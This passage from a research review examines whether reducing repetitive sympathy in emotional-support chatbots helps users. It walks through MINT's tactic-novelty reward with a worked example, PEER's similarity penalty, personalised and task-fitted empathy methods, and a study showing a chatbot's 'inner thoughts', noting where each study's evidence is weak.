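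This explains how the least thorough psychiatric interviewer could get the highest rating for expertise. The psychiatrists who played patients for Schmidgall and colleagues were much better judges because they knew which facts the chatbot had missed. Real patients' ratings might therefore follow the quality of the diagnosis less closely.

Patients also cannot lose interest because of a missing question they do not notice. If sympathy lowers engagement by interfering with the task, it must do so through something patients can notice, such as a slow pace, a delayed answer or a question that ignores what they just said.

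## Whether varying the empathy brings the ratings back

If repetition lowers users' ratings, a chatbot that repeats itself less should get higher ones. OpenAI removed some stock reassurance from ChatGPT in March 2026 but published no ratings of the change. Several research teams have also tried to make chatbots less formulaic, by training them, prompting them or adding something to the screen. Their results are limited evidence, because most of the scores came from language models and few of the experiments changed only the repetition.

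### How MINT rewards a change of tactic

Zhan and colleagues designed MINT to reward a model for using different tactics from those in the supporter's previous message. At each point in a conversation, the model writes eight candidate replies. The labelling model marks the tactics in every sentence, and the software calculates each tactic's share of the labels. It then calculates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of shares differs from another.

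Suppose the woman whose father wanders at night has just received two sentences of validation and one of advice. A candidate reply asks her two questions and paraphrases her problem once. The software adds 0.1 to the count for each of the ten tactics, which avoids dividing by zero later, so the counts for each message add up to 4. Validation therefore has a share of 2.1 ÷ 4 = 0.525 in the previous message and 0.1 ÷ 4 = 0.025 in the candidate. For each tactic, the software divides the new share by the old one, takes the natural logarithm and multiplies the result by the new share:

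| Tactic | Previous message: count | Previous message: share | Candidate: count | Candidate: share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 2 | 0.525 | 0 | 0.025 | −0.08 |
| Advice | 1 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.025 | −0.06 |
| Questioning | 0 | 0.025 | 2 | 0.525 | 1.60 |
| Paraphrasing | 0 | 0.025 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.66 |
| Each of the other six | 0 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2.12, which is the candidate's novelty score. Another candidate with two validations and one piece of advice would score 0, even if its wording were new.

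Rewarding novelty alone would encourage replies that change the subject, so MINT also uses a quality score. The score comes from a model trained on over 36,000 pairs of counselling replies to predict which reply in a pair is better. MINT rescales quality and novelty so that the worst of the eight candidates on each gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds the two. A candidate with 0.7 for quality and 0.9 for novelty totals 1.6, so it beats one with 1.0 and 0.2, which totals 1.2. Replies longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words) lose some of their reward.

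The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each candidate with the average of its group of eight. It then makes the model more likely to produce above-average replies and less likely to produce below-average ones.

The novelty score can miss repetition in two ways. It compares each reply with only one earlier message, so a chatbot could score 2.12 every time by alternating between the two messages in the example. It also gives a reply credit for new tactics even if the reply keeps all the old ones. If the candidate had repeated both validations and the advice before asking its questions and paraphrasing, it would have scored 0.73 despite reusing every earlier tactic.

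### What the training changed

Zhan and colleagues tried MINT on two Qwen models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The models wrote replies at 315 points in 50 conversations. An LLM judge then scored each reply from 1 to 5 for three desirable behaviours (validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more and demonstrating understanding) and three undesirable ones (unsolicited advice, talking about oneself and dismissing emotions). The "judged empathy" in this table is the average of the six, with the undesirable ones reversed:

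| | 1.7B: judged empathy | 1.7B: stickiness | 1.7B: words | 4B: judged empathy | 4B: stickiness | 4B: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters (same for both) | 2.90 | 0.27 | 21 | 2.90 | 0.27 | 21 |
| Plain instruction to be empathetic | 3.60 | 0.51 | 70 | 3.75 | 0.57 | 75 |
| Prompt describing the ten tactics | 3.90 | 0.45 | 67 | 3.88 | 0.52 | 74 |
| Same prompt, plus the tactics already used | 3.89 | 0.40 | 66 | 3.78 | 0.40 | 73 |
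| Training for quality | 4.42 | 0.65 | 199 | 4.62 | 0.67 | 205 |
| Training for quality and less predictable words | 4.38 | 0.63 | 168 | 4.58 | 0.57 | 149 |
| Training for quality and many tactics per reply | 3.56 | 0.86 | 241 | 3.49 | 0.86 | 197 |
| MINT | 4.54 | 0.51 | 171 | 4.67 | 0.42 | 170 |

Training for quality alone greatly raised the judge's empathy scores but also made the replies more repetitive. The extra repetition came from using more tactics at once, about 6.5 per reply. A model that picked that many tactics at random would have a stickiness of about 0.65.

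MINT reduced the 4B model's stickiness from 0.57 to 0.42. The model used almost as many tactics per reply as it had with the plain instruction (4.67 and 4.65), so the drop came from a change in which tactics it chose. The 1.7B model's stickiness was unchanged at 0.51.

In the paper's main result, MINT raised judged empathy by an average of 25.3% over the plain instruction. But training for quality alone produced 87% of that gain on the smaller model and 95% on the larger one. The reward for novelty added only 0.12 points on the smaller model and 0.05 on the larger.

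Its clearest benefit was less unsolicited advice. Scores for this fell from 1.54 to 1.19 on the smaller model and from 1.73 to 1.11 on the larger. Scores for demonstrating understanding rose on the larger model, from 4.05 to 4.30, but not on the smaller one (3.14 and 3.10), so only the larger model's scores fit the idea that less repetition makes a chatbot seem to understand better.

### Prompting against repetition

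A prompt can reduce repetition without training. Zhan and colleagues described the ten tactics to the models and told them to use a variety. In another version, the prompt also listed the tactics in each earlier message and told the model to prioritise those it had not used. This second prompt brought stickiness down to 0.40 on both models, lower than MINT's score on either. The paper's abstract says that MINT beat every alternative on both empathy and stickiness, but the paper's results contradict the claim about stickiness.

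Comparing the two prompts also comes close to isolating the effect of repetition, since the main difference is that only one lists the tactics already used. Adding the list reduced stickiness by 0.05 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger, with hardly any change in length. The judge's empathy score did not rise on either model, and on the larger one it fell from 3.88 to 3.78.

Other kinds of variety did no better. Rewarding less predictable word choices left stickiness as high as it was with the plain instruction, or higher, so a model can vary its words and still repeat the same tactics. Rewarding many different tactics within each reply backfired. One of the ten tactics is telling personal stories, and the larger model's score for talking about itself rose from 1.08 to 4.23 out of 5.

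The researchers also had the models write five candidate replies and choose one partly at random. With the plain instruction, this reduced stickiness to about 0.4 but lowered judged empathy to 3.22 and 3.51, probably because the replies became shorter and sparser.

### Whether MINT replaces one formula with another

MINT may have trained the models to avoid giving advice more than to adapt to what the user says. In their training conversations, older chatbots had given advice in 64% to 89% of their replies, so the easiest way to differ from them was to stop giving advice, whatever the user had just said.

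The paper prints three replies from the larger MINT model, to someone exhausted after a promotion, someone considering therapy and someone who has lost a job. All three open with "It sounds like you're" and end by asking about a small step the person could take. Three examples can't show how common this pattern is, but MINT's reward doesn't discourage it, because the novelty score doesn't take wording into account or compare one conversation with another.

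Labelling errors may also make the replies look more varied than they are. In one example, the human supporter's last message was a question, and the smaller MINT model asked three more in its reply. The labelling model missed all three, so the paper counts every tactic in the reply as new.

Users do not always need variety. If the woman tries the door alarm and asks what else she could do, a second piece of advice is the right reply, but MINT would penalize the repetition. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes that training goals should shift with the user's needs, which might move from reassurance to understanding and later to practical guidance. On this view, a chatbot should change its tactics when the person's needs change, not merely because it has just used them.

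### Why the least repetitive supporters scored lowest

The human supporters repeated themselves least and got the lowest empathy scores in the experiment. This may be partly because their messages were much shorter than the models' replies, but scoring each message separately also put the supporters at a disadvantage.

A supporter might validate in one message, paraphrase in the next and ask a question in the third. If the judge gives each message 5 for the behaviour it contains and 1 for each behaviour it lacks, the supporter averages 2.33 across the three desirable behaviours. A chatbot that does all three in every message averages 5. Someone rating the whole conversation could reasonably give both full marks, and might well prefer the supporter, who never repeated a tactic.

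The judge's instructions made this problem worse. They include a guide to good support, which recommends validating before solving problems, repeating the person's key words and asking open-ended questions. It criticises a supporter for not acknowledging a person's exhaustion before asking how they have tried to recharge. The guide's advice is sensible for one message, but a chatbot that followed it in every reply would be using the same template each time.

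So it is unsurprising that training for quality raised both judged empathy and stickiness. This kind of score is a poor test of whether repetition puts people off, because some of the behaviour that makes a conversation repetitive also raises the score. The judge's input included the earlier messages, but humans had written them all, so it never showed one of these models repeating itself. The judge's scores agreed with experts' ratings about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but that check also used only conversations with human supporters.

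No user talked to the trained models. Zhan and colleagues say that live testing would involve asking people to share distressing experiences with an AI, and would need safeguards such as access to human support and a debriefing afterwards. Their results show that training can change a model's tactics, but not whether users would rate the model higher.

### A penalty for similar replies

In *PEER*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a penalty for repetition in full conversations, where the model had to continue from its own earlier replies. They also used GRPO, and noticed that the model's replies became more repetitive late in training. They therefore divided the reward for each candidate reply by a number that grew with the reply's similarity in meaning to the other candidates and to earlier messages. For a long reply with an average similarity of 0.5 to both, the divisor would be 1.5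 × 1.5 = 2.25, compared with 1.44 for a similarity of 0.2.

The earlier messages include the user's own, so the penalty could also discourage paraphrasing, one of the better ways to show understanding.

The team compared otherwise identical versions of the model with and without the penalty. Language models played the people seeking support in these tests and also did the scoring:

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
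|---|---|---|
| Judged diversity | 67.87 | 78.45 |
| Judged empathy | 90.96 | 92.65 |
| Judged safety | 96.28 | 91.64 |
| Simulated person's emotional score at the end | 73.50 | 85.07 |
| Conversations that ended in failure | 13.5% | 4.5% |

Judged empathy rose by less than two points, which could easily be chance, but the simulated people ended in a much better state. Most of the improvement came from having fewer bad conversations, since the share of outright successes hardly changed (42.5% and 43.5%). If real users reacted the same way, most of the harm from repetition would be to something empathy ratings don't measure. That would fit the psychiatric interviews, in which engagement fell but perceived empathy did not.

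However, a language model playing someone in distress may not get bored or irritated as a person would. The lower safety score is also a concern, because a model pushed to avoid familiar sentences might avoid some useful ones, such as a recommendation to see a doctor.

### Replies fitted to the user

Varying the wording helps little if the new sentence fits the user no better than the old one. In *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tried to make replies more specific. They first trained a model on human support conversations, but it overused phrases like "It sounds like..." and "I'm sorry to hear that...". They then had the model infer the user's personality, feelings and intentions from the conversation, criticise its own reply and rewrite it. Finally, they trained the model to prefer the rewritten replies to the originals. They ran this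 process twice.

The paper calls this learning users' "implicit preferences". Users had not stated any preferences, so the model was learning from its own guesses about what they wanted.

Fifty undergraduates in this study each talked to a chatbot for at least eight turns and rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The retrained versions scored higher than the original on all seven, with notable gains in engagement, helpfulness and informativeness. The original had already done well on empathy. Four graduate students also compared the versions reply by reply, in conversations of at least ten turns, and preferred the retrained ones.

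This is roughly what one would expect if formulaic sympathy damages engagement more than it damages perceived empathy. But the retrained chatbots also gave more information and more practical help, which could explain the engagement ratings just as well. The share of distinct word pairs, a common measure of variety in wording, rose only from 90.8% to 91.4%. When Ye and colleagues also had GPT-4o score replies in 100 test conversations, empathy rose slightly more than engagement (from 2.56 to 3.42, against 2.78 to 3.54).

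A less formulaic reply can also be worse. In one of the paper's examples, a student says that research is painful and lonely and that they want to drop out, and the retrained model replies that "quitting isn't an option yet". "I'm sorry to hear that" would have been much kinder, though less specific.

*Empathy-R1* (2025) targets stock phrases more directly. Its scoring model is trained to tell good answers from bad ones, and the bad examples include generic sentences that appear often in the training conversations. This could discourage a sentence that a chatbot uses with everyone, even if only once per conversation, which MINT cannot do because it compares neighbouring messages.

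### Different amounts of empathy for different tasks

Some users may mind repeated sympathy less than sympathy offered when they only wanted help with an email. Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, tried to match the amount of empathy to the task. They used the SENSE-7 conversations, in which office workers said beforehand how much empathy they wanted and rated afterwards how much they got. The workers wanted far more empathy when dealing with a distressing situation than when learning a skill. Across eight kinds of task, the gap between desired and perceived empathy averaged 0.49.

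The researchers grouped the tasks into four types and trained an adapter, a small add-on to a language model, for each. With the adapters, the average gap shrank to 0.12.

Users had rated whole conversations with the original chatbots, but nobody talked to the adapted models. The 0.12 figure relies on a scoring model's estimates of how much empathy users would have perceived, which correlated at only 0.43 with real ratings. The adapters also did better than prompts at producing the style of empathy the researchers wanted for each task. This is weak evidence that users would like them, because the researchers had defined the style and trained the adapters on examples of it.

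One example suggests that the adapters could make stock phrases more common. A user with cancer asks a factual question about how a type of immunotherapy works. The unadapted model gives the technical details and a reminder to consult a doctor. The adapted model also tells the user that they are doing "an amazing job", that they are "not alone in this journey" and that it will support them "every step of the way", all of which would suit almost any patient.

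Shayegani and colleagues also found that the effect of an empathetic prompt faded as conversations lengthened from two turns to ten, while the adapters kept the empathy up. They present this as an advantage of the adapters, but that is true only if people still want as much sympathy in the tenth reply as in the first. No users rated these longer conversations.

### Showing the chatbot's reactions

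Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer (2025), in *Using a Secondary Channel to Display the Internal Empathic Resonance*, showed a chatbot's "inner thoughts" next to its replies without changing the replies themselves. They asked 188 people to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes about a difficult situation with another person. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a thought of up to six words, such as "Longing for connection is painful". Half the participants saw these thoughts in a separate box, and the other half saw only the replies.

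All the participants rated their whole conversation on the PETS questionnaire, which is the kind of rating MINT lacks. The median score for perceived empathy was 74.0 out of 100 among people who saw the thoughts, 14.7% higher than the 64.5 among those who didn't. The two groups' scores overlapped a good deal. A randomly chosen person who saw the thoughts would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 60% of the time.

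The thoughts also raised the median score for understanding and trust from 67.1 to 73.8. They did not significantly affect the number or length of messages people sent, and the researchers did not ask people how engaged they felt.

The experiment shows that extra expressions of empathy in nearly every turn need not lower perceived empathy, at least over about ten turns. Some of the thoughts even claimed feelings, as in "That makes me feel frustrated". If people simply reject such claims from a machine, the ratings should have fallen. But Schmidmaier and colleagues did not measure authenticity, and in Seitz's experiments, similar claims made a chatbot seem warmer but less authentic. The experiment also does not test whether repetition does harm, because the chatbot wrote its replies in the same way for both groups.

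The thoughts may have worked because they responded to what each person had just written, or because people liked seeing a sign of activity in the box, whatever the text was. Researchers could use the same set-up to separate these explanations and test repetition, by showing some users a new thought each time and others "I understand how you feel" before every reply. The study also shows that live testing is feasible. The researchers excluded people whose mental health conditions were uncontrolled and seriously affected their daily lives, and they displayed helpline numbers during the conversation.

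### Less repetition over a longer period

Researchers tried reducing repetition with real users long before chatbots used LLMs. *Active Assistance Technology for Health-Related Behavior Change*, a review of systems that encourage healthier habits, describes several experiments by Bickmore and colleagues, including one in which users of an exercise coach found its repetitiveness annoying. In a later study, the team made a dialogue system less repetitive and enabled it to tell stories. The changes improved long-term engagement, which supports the view that repetition drives people away, but they had a negative effect on users' behaviour. The stories may have contributed to both results, since people may return for a good story without changing their habits.
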